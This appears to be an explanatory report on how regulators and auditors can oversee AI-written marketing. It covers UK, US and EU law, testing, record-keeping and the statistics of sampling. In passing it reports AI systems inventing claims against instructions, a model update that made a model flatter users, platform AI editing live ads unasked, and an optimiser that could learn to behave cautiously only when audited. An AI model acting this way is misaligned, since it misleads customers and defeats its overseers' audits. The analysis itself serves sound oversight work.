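Most businesses are not legally required to have a person approve each marketing message. For a British shop or betting company, many of the duties that govern who receives a message come from data-protection law. On 13 November 2026, the UK regulator, still known as the ICO, published a study of how language models and AI agents are changing online advertising. The central finding of *AdTech 3.0* (2026) is that these technologies create no new data-protection requirements, though they can change how organisations need to understand and apply the existing ones. The study makes no new rules, but the ICO will use its findings in a forthcoming code of practice on AI and automated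 decisions.

In the ICO's view, an organisation remains responsible when an agent runs or optimises its campaign. If a pharmacy's agent used customers' questions about their illnesses to choose who saw an ad, the pharmacy could not answer a complaint by saying that the software made the choice. Meta's new terms make advertisers "solely responsible" for its AI edits, but Meta may still have duties of its own. A contract can settle who pays whom, but each company still answers to the regulator for the personal data it is responsible for.

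The ICO also expects organisations to get evidence from their suppliers about data sources, purposes, responsibilities and controls, and not to rely only on labels or promises in a contract. This is sensible, but a shop that spends $200 a day cannot negotiate for such evidence the way a large retailer can. It will probably get the platform's standard documentation, which may not explain why a particular customer saw a particular ad.

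Inferences are harder to check than data sources. The ICO warns that advertising systems may combine conversations, behaviour and other signals to infer things that people never disclosed and would not expect a system to work out. Organisations need to know which inferences affect how ads are chosen, particularly when they involve *special category data*, the legal term for sensitive information such as health, religion or sexual orientation. A review of the database would not reveal an inference like the one in the free-bet example. The company would have to compare the customers who received its offers with those who did not.

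Data-protection law does not require anyone to approve the wording of a message. But under the UK's version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must assess the risks before it starts any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, which can easily include large-scale profiling for marketing. It must also be able to show that it complies, so it needs records.

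If a campaign relies on consent, the records must show that each customer agreed in the way the Court of Appeal required in RTM's case. An auditor could pick 200 recipients of last month's emails and ask for proof that each one consented and a record of any later withdrawal. The ICO thinks greater automation should make it easier to pass these choices along the chain of advertising companies, but a withdrawal can get lost at any intermediary through which an agent buys ads.

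### General advertising and consumer rules

The general rules in the United States and the European Union also apply to machine-written messages, but none requires a person to read each message before it is sent.

| Rule | Applies from | What it demands besides a lawful result |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, ban on deceptive and unfair practices | 1938 | Evidence for factual claims before the business makes them |
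| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | December 2007 | Proof of factual claims if a court or authority asks for it |
| EU Digital Services Act | February 2024 in full | Ad labels on platforms, and public ad archives from the largest ones |
| EU AI Act, ban on harmful manipulation | February 2025 | Nothing further |
| EU AI Act, transparency duties | August 2026 | Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes, and machine-readable marks on generated content |

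The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim or an omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It does not have to prove intent to deceive. Under its substantiation policy, an advertiser must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If a shop emails customers an AI-generated claim that a running shoe relieves knee pain, and has no scientific evidence for it, the claim is unlawful when sent, even if a study later supports it.

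This duty applies to claims, and there may be far fewer claims than messages. A shop can meet it without reading 40,000 emails if it has evidence for 30 claims and software that reliably limits the generator to those 30. If the generator can invent claims, as one of El and Zou's models did, the shop cannot know that it has evidence for the claims it sends.

The FTC can also act against an *unfair* practice. It must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits do not outweigh it. The FTC could use this power against harmful targeting even when every message is true, but it would need records of who received which message to show the injury.

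The EU directive, which each member state has put into its own law, bans misleading and aggressive commercial practices. Authorities do not have to prove intent or negligence, so a trader cannot plead that nobody knew what the software had written. Authorities usually judge a practice by its effect on the average consumer. But if the trader could reasonably foresee that the practice would affect only a clearly identifiable group who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, they judge it by its effect on the average member of that group. That could help someone like the woman with the free bet, although the betting company would dispute what it could have foreseen. An authority may also treat a claim as false when the trader cannot prove it, so a trader that keeps no records takes a considerable risk.

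The Digital Services Act directly limits the choice of recipients. Online platforms may not show anyone ads based on profiling that uses special category data, or show ads based on profiling with personal data to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. They must tell users who is behind an ad and the main criteria for showing it to them, and the largest platforms must keep the archives that a later section covers. But these duties apply to platforms. A betting company that emails customers from its own database is not acting as a platform, so the limits would not have applied to the emails RTM received.

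The AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and those that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. In both cases the system must materially distort behaviour and cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The ban applies whether distorting behaviour is the system's objective or only its effect. This matters because an optimiser built only to increase sales may single out problem gamblers. The listed vulnerabilities do not include gambling problems, so a claimant would have to argue that they amount to a disability or are part of someone's economic situation. The preamble also states that ordinary advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves manipulative.

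The Act's transparency duties require a shop's chatbot to make clear that it is an AI system unless that is obvious. A machine-written marketing email needs no visible label. The company that supplies the generator must mark its output in a form that software can detect, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving suppliers of systems already on the market more time to comply. An auditor should therefore not treat an unmarked email as evidence that a person wrote it.

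## What must a firm test and record before it lets the system send?

A firm that cannot read every message can instead approve the system that writes and sends them, as Gupta proposed in his comment on Notice 26-14. The firm would test the generator before using it, monitor its output, pass the riskiest messages to a person, and have someone independent of the team using it challenge the results. It would also document its controls well enough for an examiner to judge them directly instead of spot-checking a few emails. Because the firm approves the system before the messages are written, an auditor also needs a record of each message to know what customers received.

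### The bank guidance behind the proposal

Gupta wants to borrow the methods banks use to control their statistical models, such as those for credit decisions. He cites SR 26-2, the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued jointly in April 2026. Under this guidance, a bank generally validates a model before first use by checking how reliable it is and where it fails. Experts then challenge the results, and they should be independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing to force changes. If the bank urgently needs the model before validation is complete, it can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely.

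Gupta does not mention that the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents. In a footnote, the regulators call these "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to choose suitable controls. The guidance covers other models that turn data into numerical estimates, which would include many optimisers. A bank that followed it strictly might therefore validate the software that predicts who will answer an email, but not the software that writes it.

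The guidance is also voluntary, and it mainly describes the risks of financial losses and bad decisions at the bank, not harm to customers. KPMG, the accounting firm, reports that the regulators plan to ask for information on generative and agentic AI. Gupta's steps are still sensible, but a broker-dealer could not yet claim that bank examiners have accepted them for text generators.

### Approved claims and forbidden outputs

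To approve its system, the betting company with the Friday free bet would start with a list of claims that the generator may use. The entry for "£10 free bet" would give the full terms, the evidence that the company honours them, the date the offer ends and the name of whoever approved it. The end date matters because a true claim may become false when the offer ends.

El and Zou's models invented product details despite instructions to keep to a list, so instructing the generator is not enough. A safer design lets the generator write only the text around the claims, while ordinary software inserts the amounts, dates and terms from a database. A second program rejects any draft that contains a number or offer not on the list. This check will miss some implied claims. "Friday could be the night your luck turns" contains no number, but to someone who has lost heavily it suggests that another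 bet will win the money back.

The company also needs a test suite, a fixed set of inputs with a rule for passing each one. Gupta would build it from what FINRA's rule forbids, such as prohibited claims, misleading performance figures and missing risk warnings. The betting company could ask for an email to a customer who has just lost £400, and fail any draft that mentions winning it back. It could enter a customer who has excluded himself from gambling, and pass the system only if it sends nothing. In a chat test, a simulated customer might write that she needs to win her rent. The assistant should stop offering bets and tell her where to get help.

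A generator can produce different outputs from the same input, so one successful run proves little. A fault that occurs once in 200 runs would occur about 200 times in a campaign of 40,000 messages.

The company also has to test the generator and the optimiser together. The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators advise banks to assess the combined risk of models that interact. In the free-bet example, the generator and the optimiser would each pass a separate test but cause harm together. The company could catch this before launch by running the whole system on simulated customers, some of whom show signs of a gambling problem, and recording which ones get the offers.

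### First release and stopping rules

Simulated customers only do what their designers thought of, so the company should next send to a small number of real ones, such as 500 chosen at random from 40,000. At a minute per message, one person could read all 500 messages in little more than a working day. Finding no faults would rule out only common ones, because a sample of 500 would more often than not miss a fault that affects one message in a thousand.

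Some advertising agencies already recommend small first tests, mainly to learn what sells. *Brainlabs warns Meta's AI creative could leave brands unsure what worked* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Liz DeAngelis of the agency Brainlabs advises trying Meta's image generator on a small, defined part of a campaign with a clear comparison. *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools* (Gray, 2026) describes a similar test that another agency, Edge Marketing, ran for an online shop. The agency gave one version of an ad an AI-generated background and left the product image and text unchanged. Over a month, the AI version brought in five purchases and the original brought in none.

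The AI version also received twice the spending, and five purchases are very few, so Edge Marketing rightly drew no broad conclusion. For an audit, counting only purchases is a more basic fault, because a variation may get more clicks while misleading the customer, as Ori Gold of the agency Bench Media told Gray. The betting company's first release should therefore also count complaints, requests to stop the emails, and large deposits soon after an offer.

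Before the full launch, the company decides which results will stop the campaign. It might program the software to:

- stop everything if one message goes to a customer who has excluded himself
- withdraw any variant that contains a claim from outside the list
- stop sending if the number of stored messages falls below the number sent
- pause all free bets if the 2% of customers with the heaviest losses receive more than 4% of them.

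The company should fix these thresholds in advance, because a manager who sees sales rising will easily find reasons to carry on. The software should act on them without waiting for a meeting. But a threshold can only help if some messages are still unsent. If the system sends 40,000 emails in ten minutes, nobody can stop a fault in time. At 5,000 an hour, a fault that the company notices after 90 minutes has reached at most 7,500 people.

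### When the approved system changes

The approval applies to one combination of model, instructions, data and goal. If the company replaces the model, it needs to rerun the whole test suite, even if the supplier calls the new version a minor improvement. It also needs to do this if it changes the instructions or the optimiser's goal, for example from the number of customers who return to the amount they deposit. An added training signal in an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, and OpenAI's standard evaluations did not catch the problem.

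FINRA warns that an AI agent with a poorly designed reward may make decisions that harm investors. The law firm Debevoise, in *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), suggests testing before launch and again as models or uses change. The bank guidance also calls for new analysis when a model is put to a new use. For example, a generator's test results on football bets don't show how it will perform on casino games.

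Many firms rent the model that writes their messages, and the supplier may change it without asking them. The Federal Reserve and other bank regulators acknowledge that a supplier may withhold its code and data, but they still expect a bank to understand and monitor what it buys. A betting company can run its test suite without seeing the supplier's code. It should also ask for a fixed version of the model and advance notice of updates, though a small firm may get neither.

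The optimiser is harder to deal with because it is designed to change the campaign every day, so the approval soon seems to apply to a system that no longer exists. Bank regulators may have had a similar worry. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* attributes their exclusion of generative AI to the technology changing so fast that any fixed framework would soon be out of date.

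A firm can answer much of this objection by approving limits on what the system may do rather than one fixed state of the system. It keeps the generator's version and instructions fixed, lets the optimiser choose only among texts that passed the checks, and caps the number of offers per customer. The optimiser may then move money between variants without a new approval, but it may not add a claim or an audience. Gold makes a similar distinction from experience. He thinks Meta's software is very good at deciding which approved ad to show to whom, but not yet reliable enough to decide what a brand should say. Bench Media therefore uses it more for matching ads to people and keeps tight human control over the message.

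That division suits an agency worried about a client's brand. It would not have protected the woman with the free bet, so a betting company also has to limit who the system can choose to message.

It also has to compare the campaign with its state at approval, not just with the previous week. Suppose the heaviest losers receive 2% of the free bets at approval, and their share grows by a twentieth each week, to 2.1%, then 2.2%. A rule that reacts only to weekly growth of more than a tenth would never take effect, although their share would exceed 7% after six months. The fixed limit of 4% would stop the campaign after 15 weeks. But a firm can set limits only on harms it has thought of, so someone has to look through what the system sent to find the others.

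### The record of each message

The table shows the entry the betting company would need for its Friday email and the harm an auditor could not detect if a field were missing.

| Field | Sample entry | Undetectable without it |
|---|---|---|
| Final text and images, as shown | "Your £10 free bet ends at midnight", with full terms and picture | False or banned wording |
| Generator version and instructions | Version 4.2, instruction set 17 | None of the four harms, but the cause of a fault would be very hard to find |
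| Customer data and inferences used | No bet for 4 days; £1,900 lost this month; 81% predicted chance of a response | An accurate offer that harms a vulnerable recipient |
| Time and recipient | Friday, 19:42; customer 80417 | Unequal treatment of groups; pressure that builds up over many messages |
| Response | Opened 19:44; £600 deposited by 03:10 | Pressure that builds up, because nobody can see what she did between messages |

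The first field should hold the finished message rather than a template and a link to the price list, because the price list will have changed by the time an auditor uses it. Storage costs little, because 40,000 emails of 50 kilobytes each take up only about two gigabytes. If an auditor finds a false email that came from instruction set 17, they can use the second field to search for every other email that came from it.

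Even a complete set of such entries leaves out people who received nothing, such as women whom a lender's software never offers a loan. The firm must therefore also record, for each round of sending, which customers the software considered, which it chose, and what goal it was pursuing. An auditor can then compare the women it passed over with the men it selected.

FINRA's current advice covers only part of this record. *GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's December 2025 oversight report, suggests that firms monitor prompts, responses and outputs. This may include logging prompts and outputs, tracking which model version the firm used and when, and having people check regularly for errors or bias. Debevoise considers this much more specific than the previous year's advice.

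These are suggestions, and they concern whether the generator works properly. The logging advice does not cover recipients or their responses, so a broker-dealer that kept only prompts and outputs could find a false statement about a bond fund but might miss harmful targeting. FINRA adds that firms using AI agents may want to track the agents' actions and decisions, which would include the choice of recipients if an agent makes it.

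### Ads that the platform changes

An advertiser often cannot fill in the first field for platform ads. Rijo reports that agencies found Meta's tools adding links, translating text and generating images in live ads without a request, and that one agency, Exverus, took down running ads to remove the changes. Susan Harangi of Edge Marketing told Gray that Meta switches on several of these features by default and can later apply new ones to ads already running. Gold's examples included a crop that hides a disclaimer and a rewording that changes the meaning of an offer. He said this did not happen on every campaign, but often enough for checks to become routine.

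Platform settings are therefore part of the system that a firm approves. Before launch, the firm should save a dated copy of every setting that can change the text, the picture or the audience, and check the settings again whenever it duplicates an ad or the platform adds a feature. In *AI In Regulated Paid Media*, Jensen (2026) recommends auditing such settings at both Google and Meta. A firm may have to search for them. For example, the setting for website discounts is in Commerce Manager, according to Hutchinson.

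When Bench Media finds an unacceptable change, it pauses the ad, switches off the feature, restores the approved version and checks the live ad again after republishing. Because the correction would otherwise destroy the evidence, a firm that expects an audit should first save a copy of the altered ad, with the time and any figures on who saw it.

Such checks produce only a sample of what the platform showed. DeAngelis complains that Meta may keep changing an ad without an approval process or detailed reporting of what it changed. According to Google's *AI Transparency in ads*, people in some countries can open a panel called "How this ad was made" on ads with AI-made or AI-edited material, so Google must keep some record of AI's part in an ad. An auditor would also need a record of every version, its dates and its audience.

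The advertiser carries the risk in the meantime. The UK's Advertising Standards Authority applies its code however the content was created, according to its *AI and Deepfakes*. Rijo (2026), in *Meta delays its AI terms to November 20*, reports that Meta postponed its "solely responsible" terms by three weeks from 30 October after complaints from publishers and advertisers. A business accepts the terms by continuing to advertise, and so takes responsibility for versions it may have no copy of. A firm that sells investments or medicines can reduce the risk by switching the features off, or by making sensitive claims only by email, where it controls the final text.

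### Chat and other short-lived messages

A chat reply may disappear when the customer closes the window, so the firm has to save it as soon as the software produces it, along with the rest of the conversation. The record must also include any product page or customer file the assistant consulted, because an error may have started there.

Firms would like to keep fewer records of their most routine messages. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) asks what difficulties they have in supervising and storing short-lived, mainly factual messages that software creates without human help, such as account balances, order updates and price alerts that a customer has set up. If FINRA relaxes the duties for these messages, it will need a narrow definition. No human helps to write the messages in an AI-run campaign either, so only the word "factual" would separate the two. Even a factual message such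 as "Your balance is $12" is also marketing if an optimiser sends it whenever the customer is most likely to deposit more money.

Arroyave's argument that capture comes before review applies most strongly to chat. When a new messaging service becomes popular, a broker-dealer has to wait for its archiving supplier to build a connection, then test it and check that the copies are complete. He wants FINRA either to set minimum technical standards for capture or to protect firms that chose and monitored their supplier carefully. Such protection would be fair if it applied only to firms that stop marketing on a channel as soon as they learn that capture has failed, because a firm that keeps sending has decided to do without records.

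The firm can detect archiving failures by comparing the number of messages sent each day with the number archived. If the delivery system logged 40,000 messages and the archive holds 39,200, 800 are missing. These may all be chat replies from one faulty connection, in which case the audit would miss the least predictable part of the campaign.

### Privacy limits on logs

The sample entry reveals a lot about one woman, including what she lost this month and when she was awake. Ten thousand such entries would amount to a list of probable problem gamblers, which a thief could sell and the company's own optimiser could learn from. FINRA warns that AI agents working with sensitive data may accidentally store, disclose or misuse it. The GDPR's principle of *data minimisation* allows a company to hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and a related principle limits how long the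 company may keep it.

These principles allow an audit log, since checking for harm is a legitimate purpose, but the company has to justify each field. The log needs only the data that influenced the message, and it can often store a score instead of the bets used to calculate it. The company can replace names with codes, have a team outside marketing hold the key, and block the optimiser from reading the log. The entries are still personal data because the company can link them back to people.

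Each of these limits on stored data makes auditing harder. Without a record of the bets used to calculate a score, nobody can check whether the software calculated it correctly. If the company gives each customer a new code every week, a thief learns less, but an auditor can't see that one customer received three offers a day for a month. Testing for unequal treatment may even require data that the company never collected, such as ethnicity.

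How long to keep records is the hardest choice. The High Court ruled on SBG's emails to RTM about seven years after he received them. A company that deleted every entry after a year would have had little to show the court, but one that kept everything for eight years would hold detailed histories of millions of people who never complained. A reasonable compromise is to keep full entries for a year or two, then delete the personal details from all except those of customers who complained, customers whose losses passed a set level, and a random selection of the others. This would still fail anyone outside those groups who goes to court years later, as RTM did.

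## How many messages must be sampled, and what can a sample prove?

Suppose the betting company's log holds 10 million messages from the past three months, about 100 to each of 100,000 customers. Reading them all at a minute each would take one person more than 80 years of full-time work. An auditor who reads a few thousand chosen at random can still draw firm conclusions about common faults, but rare harms are much harder to find.

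### The chance of catching a bad message

Let p be the prevalence of bad messages and n the number the auditor draws at random. Each draw yields an acceptable message with probability 1 − p, so all n are acceptable with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one bad message is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

(This treats each message as if it went back into the pile after the draw, which makes no practical difference for a few thousand out of 10 million.)

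| Prevalence | Bad messages in 10 million | Chance that 2,000 readings include one | Readings needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | over 99.9% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 86% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 18% | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 2% | 300,000 |

The last row shows a harm that occurs once in 100,000 messages. One person would have to read for about two and a half years to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and would find three cases on average. The figures also hold only if the reader recognises every bad message, which may not be true (see the next section).

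The size of the campaign appears only in the second column. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for auditors of American listed companies, likewise notes that the number of items in a population has virtually no effect on the sample size unless the population is very small. A random sample of 2,000 messages therefore estimates the rate about as precisely in a campaign of 10 million messages as in one of 40,000. But at the same rate, the larger campaign harms far more people.

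### What a clean sample proves

If the auditor reads 2,000 messages and finds nothing wrong, prevalence could still be above zero. To find a sensible upper limit, the auditor asks how high p could be and still produce a clean sample one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*. If all 2,000 sampled messages are clean, the upper limit is 0.15%, or 15,000 bad messages among the 10 million. There may be none, but the auditor can claim only that a clean sample would have been unlikely if there were more than 15,000.

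In the 1990s, some surgeons claimed that nobody had died or suffered complications in their series of keyhole operations. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) likewise warned them, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, that the risk could still be as high as 3/n, where n is the number of patients. They recommend this formula for more than 30 patients.

Sample sizes borrowed from other fields can mislead an auditor here. In an example in the PCAOB's standard, an auditor who can tolerate a 5% failure rate in a company's controls checks 60 items, finds no failures and may reasonably conclude that the true rate is below 5%. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain no failures less than 5% of the time. But 5% of 10 million messages is 500,000, so a marketing auditor who found no failures in 60 messages from a campaign of that size could not rule out nearly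 500,000 failures.

A clean sample is also poor evidence that a campaign has improved. Suppose a manager believes that new instructions have halved the rate of false prices from 0.1% to 0.05%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works through these rates for a test of 520 prompts given to an AI model. The same calculation for 520 emails gives a 77% chance of a clean sample if the manager is right and a 59% chance if nothing has changed, so a clean sample should barely alter anyone's opinion. At rates this low, a single bad message would be stronger evidence than a clean sample, but the opposite is true at a rate of 1%, because a clean sample would then be surprising.

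The auditor could instead count faults before and after the change. To have an 80% chance of detecting that halving at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor would need about 47,000 messages from each period.

### When the harm is concentrated

Most of these numbers look hopeless because they are calculated as if the auditor knew nothing about where the bad messages are. Suppose 0.5% of customers, or 500 people, are vulnerable, and 2% of the messages they receive are harmful, such as a free bet timed to bring someone back after a heavy loss. Nobody else receives a harmful message. If everyone gets the same number of messages, harmful ones make up 0.5% × 2%, or 0.01%, of the total, which is 1,000 messages.

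A random sample of 2,000 messages from the whole campaign has only about an 18% chance of including at least one of the offending messages. If the auditor instead randomly samples 150 of the 50,000 messages sent to the vulnerable group, where 2% are offending, the chance is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95%. Reading those 150 messages would take an afternoon.

The calculation assumes that the auditor can identify the group. In practice the company would have only an imperfect flag, such as heavy losses or long sessions at night. It might pick out 2,500 people, including all 500 who are vulnerable. Only 0.4% of the messages to the flagged group would then be harmful, and an auditor who read 150 of them would have a 45% chance of finding a harmful one. Getting back to a 95% chance would take about 750 readings, still far fewer than the 30,000 needed without a flag.

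It is much worse if the flag leaves out the people the campaign harms. Sky Betting's trigger for high-risk customers was higher than anything RTM could afford to spend. An auditor who used the same trigger to choose which customers' emails to read could have gone years without reading one sent to him. The auditor therefore also has to read some messages from outside the flagged group.

Some checks need no sampling. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually any items where they cannot justify the risk of sampling. For the betting company, these would include all messages to customers who have excluded themselves, which a computer can find by comparing the list of message recipients with the list of self-excluded customers.

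### Recovering the overall rate

Estimating how many messages are harmful takes a much larger sample than finding one. If 0.2% of messages are harmful, a random sample of about 1,500 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Estimating the rate to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 31,000 messages, because the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

An auditor can do some of both by *stratified sampling*, dividing the messages into groups and sampling each group at its own rate. Say the auditor reads 1,000 of the 50,000 messages to flagged customers and 1,000 of the 9,950,000 others. The flagged sample contains 20 harmful messages and the other sample contains one.

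Dividing 21 by 2,000 would give a prevalence of about 1%, which is far too high, because half the readings came from a group that received one message in 200. To correct this, the auditor projects each group separately and adds the results, as the PCAOB's standard also requires:

| Group | Messages sent | Read | Harmful | Each reading stands for | Estimated harmful messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
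| Flagged customers | 50,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 9,950,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 9,950 | 9,950 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 2,000 | 21 | | 10,950 |

The estimated prevalence is 0.11%. The single bad message from the large group contributes about ten times as much to this estimate as the other 20 together. It is weak evidence, because one bad message in a sample of 1,000 is consistent with anything from about 250 to 55,000 bad messages in that group. The auditor can be fairly confident that the campaign mistreats flagged customers but knows much less about how many other people it harms.

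Statisticians express this loss of precision as an *effective sample size*, the number of messages chosen purely at random that would be about as informative. A common approximation divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. The result is about 1,010 for the 2,000 readings in the table, so reading the flagged messages helped find cases but added almost nothing to the precision of the overall rate.

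The same table gives a rough estimate of the share of harmful messages the flag catches. Only 1,000 of an estimated 10,950, or 9%, went to flagged customers. An auditor who reads only messages to flagged customers cannot calculate this share. Wei (2023) proposed using stratified sampling in a similar way, with groups formed by trained classifiers, to estimate what share of rule-breaking posts a platform's moderation catches.

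### How Pinterest does it

Social media companies have measured prevalence this way for years. Facebook described in *Hard Questions* (2018) how it labelled a sample to estimate the share of views that went to rule-breaking content. Facebook (2019) explained why it did not simply count complaints or removals, which can miss harmful content that people see but nobody detects or reports.

Pinterest, an image-sharing service, has published the most useful account for an auditor. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that the company has run daily for over a year. Software already gives each image a risk score. Instead of dividing images into two groups, the system makes the chance of drawing an image proportional to its views multiplied by its score. A language model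 then labels the drawn images, and the estimate corrects for their unequal chances. Apart from a small constant, the correction reduces to

estimated prevalence = Σ(Y / s) ÷ Σ(1 / s)

where s is the score of each drawn image and Y is 1 if the image breaks the rule and 0 if it does not. An image with a score of 0.5 counts twice and one with a score of 0.05 counts 20 times, which cancels out the system's preference for risky images. The views drop out of the formula because an image that many people saw was already more likely to be in the sample. The small constant is there so that even an image with a score near zero has some chance of selection.

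In three policy areas, weighting by risk raised the share of rule-breaking images in the sample by 6 to 11 times compared with weighting by views alone. The system labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day in each area, which is enough to detect week-to-week changes of roughly 5% to 6.5% in the average level.

An inaccurate risk score makes the estimated prevalence less precise but does not bias it, provided that every item can be drawn. Dobi and colleagues tested this on an artificial population by making the score progressively worse. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true prevalence, but the range of uncertainty widened by up to 63%.

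An auditor can also favor high-risk items too strongly when sampling. In the same study, using the risk score narrowed the range of uncertainty by 46% compared with ignoring it. Raising the score to the fourth power made the range almost three times as wide as using the score unchanged, because a few low-scoring images then carried very large weights.

Pinterest employees measured their own company's system, and Pinterest keeps the actual prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can check only the method, which is fully specified and uses standard survey statistics. Prevalence was only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports, an important finding for anyone who relies on complaints.

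A marketing auditor could copy most of this, but would need a different sampling unit from Pinterest's. Whether an image breaks Pinterest's rules doesn't depend on who sees it, but the Friday free bet was harmless to one customer and ruinous to the other. The auditor therefore has to sample deliveries, each consisting of a message and its recipient, and judge the two together. Dobi and colleagues leave for future work a measure of the share of each day's users who saw at least one rule-breaking item.

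### Reading one customer's whole history

A random sample of 2,000 messages cannot show pressure that builds up over time, because only about 20 of the 100,000 customers would appear in it more than once. With the same effort, the auditor could read all 100 messages sent to each of 20 customers, in order.

This is a form of *cluster sampling*, in which the auditor draws whole groups of related items. Its drawback is that 20 customers are a small sample, however many messages they received. If all 20 histories are acceptable, as many as 14% of customers might still have been under undue pressure. (The rule of three would give 15%, slightly too high for samples this small.) The sample also has only about a 10% chance of including any of the 500 vulnerable people.

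A better plan is to draw 60 histories at random from the flagged group and a smaller random sample from everyone else. The auditor should also review customers who complained, but separately, because adding them to the random sample would make the estimate too high. Software can put each history on a timeline with the customer's deposits and losses, so that the auditor can spot three offers in one evening before reading the messages.

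### Variants that share an instruction

Messages can also be related because the generator wrote them from the same instructions. If instruction set 17 describes a bonus wrongly, all 25,000 emails written from it may repeat the error, and reading 50 of them reveals little more than reading one.

The formula at the start of this section still holds for a simple random sample from the complete log when bad messages come in bunches, because each draw is random even though the messages are not independent of each other. It does not hold if the auditor takes a shortcut and reads many variants from a few instruction sets. Suppose the company used 400 instruction sets, and the auditor picked 40 of them and read 50 variants from each, which also makes 2,000 readings. If each instruction set produces either only good messages or only bad ones, the auditor has made just 40 observations. Even if all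 the messages are good, up to about 7% of the instruction sets could still be faulty, whereas applying the rule of three to 2,000 readings would have given a limit of 0.15%.

Usually the truth lies somewhere in between, because a faulty instruction spoils some variants and not others. Survey statisticians divide the sample size by a *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of messages read from each instruction set and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated messages to 1 for messages that are always good or bad together. With 50 messages from each set and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 10.8, so the 2,000 readings are worth about 185 independent ones. The limit on prevalence rises to about 1.6%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends an equivalent correction for tests of language models in which groups of questions are related, and notes that a group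 whose scores always move together counts as one observation.

The same caution applies to predictions. Even a clean, perfectly random sample of last month's messages supports a conclusion only about last month. Next month's messages may come from 30 new instruction sets, and the auditor has not observed any messages from those.

### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Sometimes people only need to decide whether to send a batch, and don't need to know the prevalence. Factories have long made such decisions by *acceptance sampling*. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, the American military first used it to test bullets during the Second World War. The military couldn't test every bullet without using them all up, but skipping the tests would have risked failures in battle. NIST stresses that the purpose is to decide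 whether a batch is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate its quality.

A simple sampling plan specifies how many items to inspect and how many faulty ones to allow. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives an example for batches of 1,000, where the inspector checks 134 items and accepts the batch if no more than three are faulty. A batch with 1% faulty items then passes 97% of the time, and one with 5% passes 8% of the time. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* calls the chance of rejecting a good batch the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. In marketing, rejecting a good batch delays the company, but accepting a bad one may cause a customer to lose her wages.

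Inspectors can save some work by taking the sample in two stages. In a second plan from the same chapter, the inspector checks 88 items, accepts the batch if at most one is faulty and rejects it if four or more are. If two or three are faulty, the inspector checks another 88 and rejects the batch if the two samples together contain five or more faulty items. The customer gets practically the same protection as with a single sample, and a good batch usually needs only the first 88 checks.

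The betting company could hold each batch of emails until someone had read a sample. But a plan that reads 134 of every thousand messages would require 1.34 million readings for the whole campaign, and it would usually accept batches with 1% faults, which is far too lenient for false prices. If the company instead treated each day's 110,000 or so messages as one batch, and sent them only when about 3,000 random readings were all clean, it could be 95% sure of stopping any batch with false prices in 0.1% or more of its messages. This would take six or seven full-time readers. It would also stop about a quarter of the batches with false prices in only 0.01% of their messages.

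Wrongly rejecting a good batch matters less to a company that can generate another in minutes than to a factory that has to scrap its parts. But being able to generate batches quickly also makes the test easier to defeat. Under the plan with 134 checks, a batch with 5% faults passes about one time in 13, so a company that kept submitting new batches from the same faulty instructions would soon get one through. The company should therefore have to find and correct the cause of a rejection before it submits another batch, and its records should include the failed batches as well as the one that passed.

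### Who draws the sample

All these calculations depend on random selection. A campaign manager who knows that the auditor reads the first 500 messages every Monday can hold a doubtful offer until Tuesday. An optimiser could produce the same pattern without anyone intending it. If its data includes the day of the week and it loses sales whenever the auditor withdraws a Monday message, it could learn to send more cautious messages on Mondays.

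Financial auditors face similar problems with human clients. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2301*, auditors should vary their procedures unpredictably from year to year. The PCAOB also inspects the auditors' work. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, it added random selections to its risk-based ones partly so that audit firms could not predict which audits it would examine.

The campaign team should not draw the sample either, because it has an interest in the result. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) already requires that the sample in independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines be chosen "without interference by the audited provider". The auditor must also justify the sample size in the report and, where appropriate, take account of personalisation, changes to the service during the year and concerns about vulnerable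 groups. A betting company that emails its own customers is outside this rule but could follow it voluntarily.

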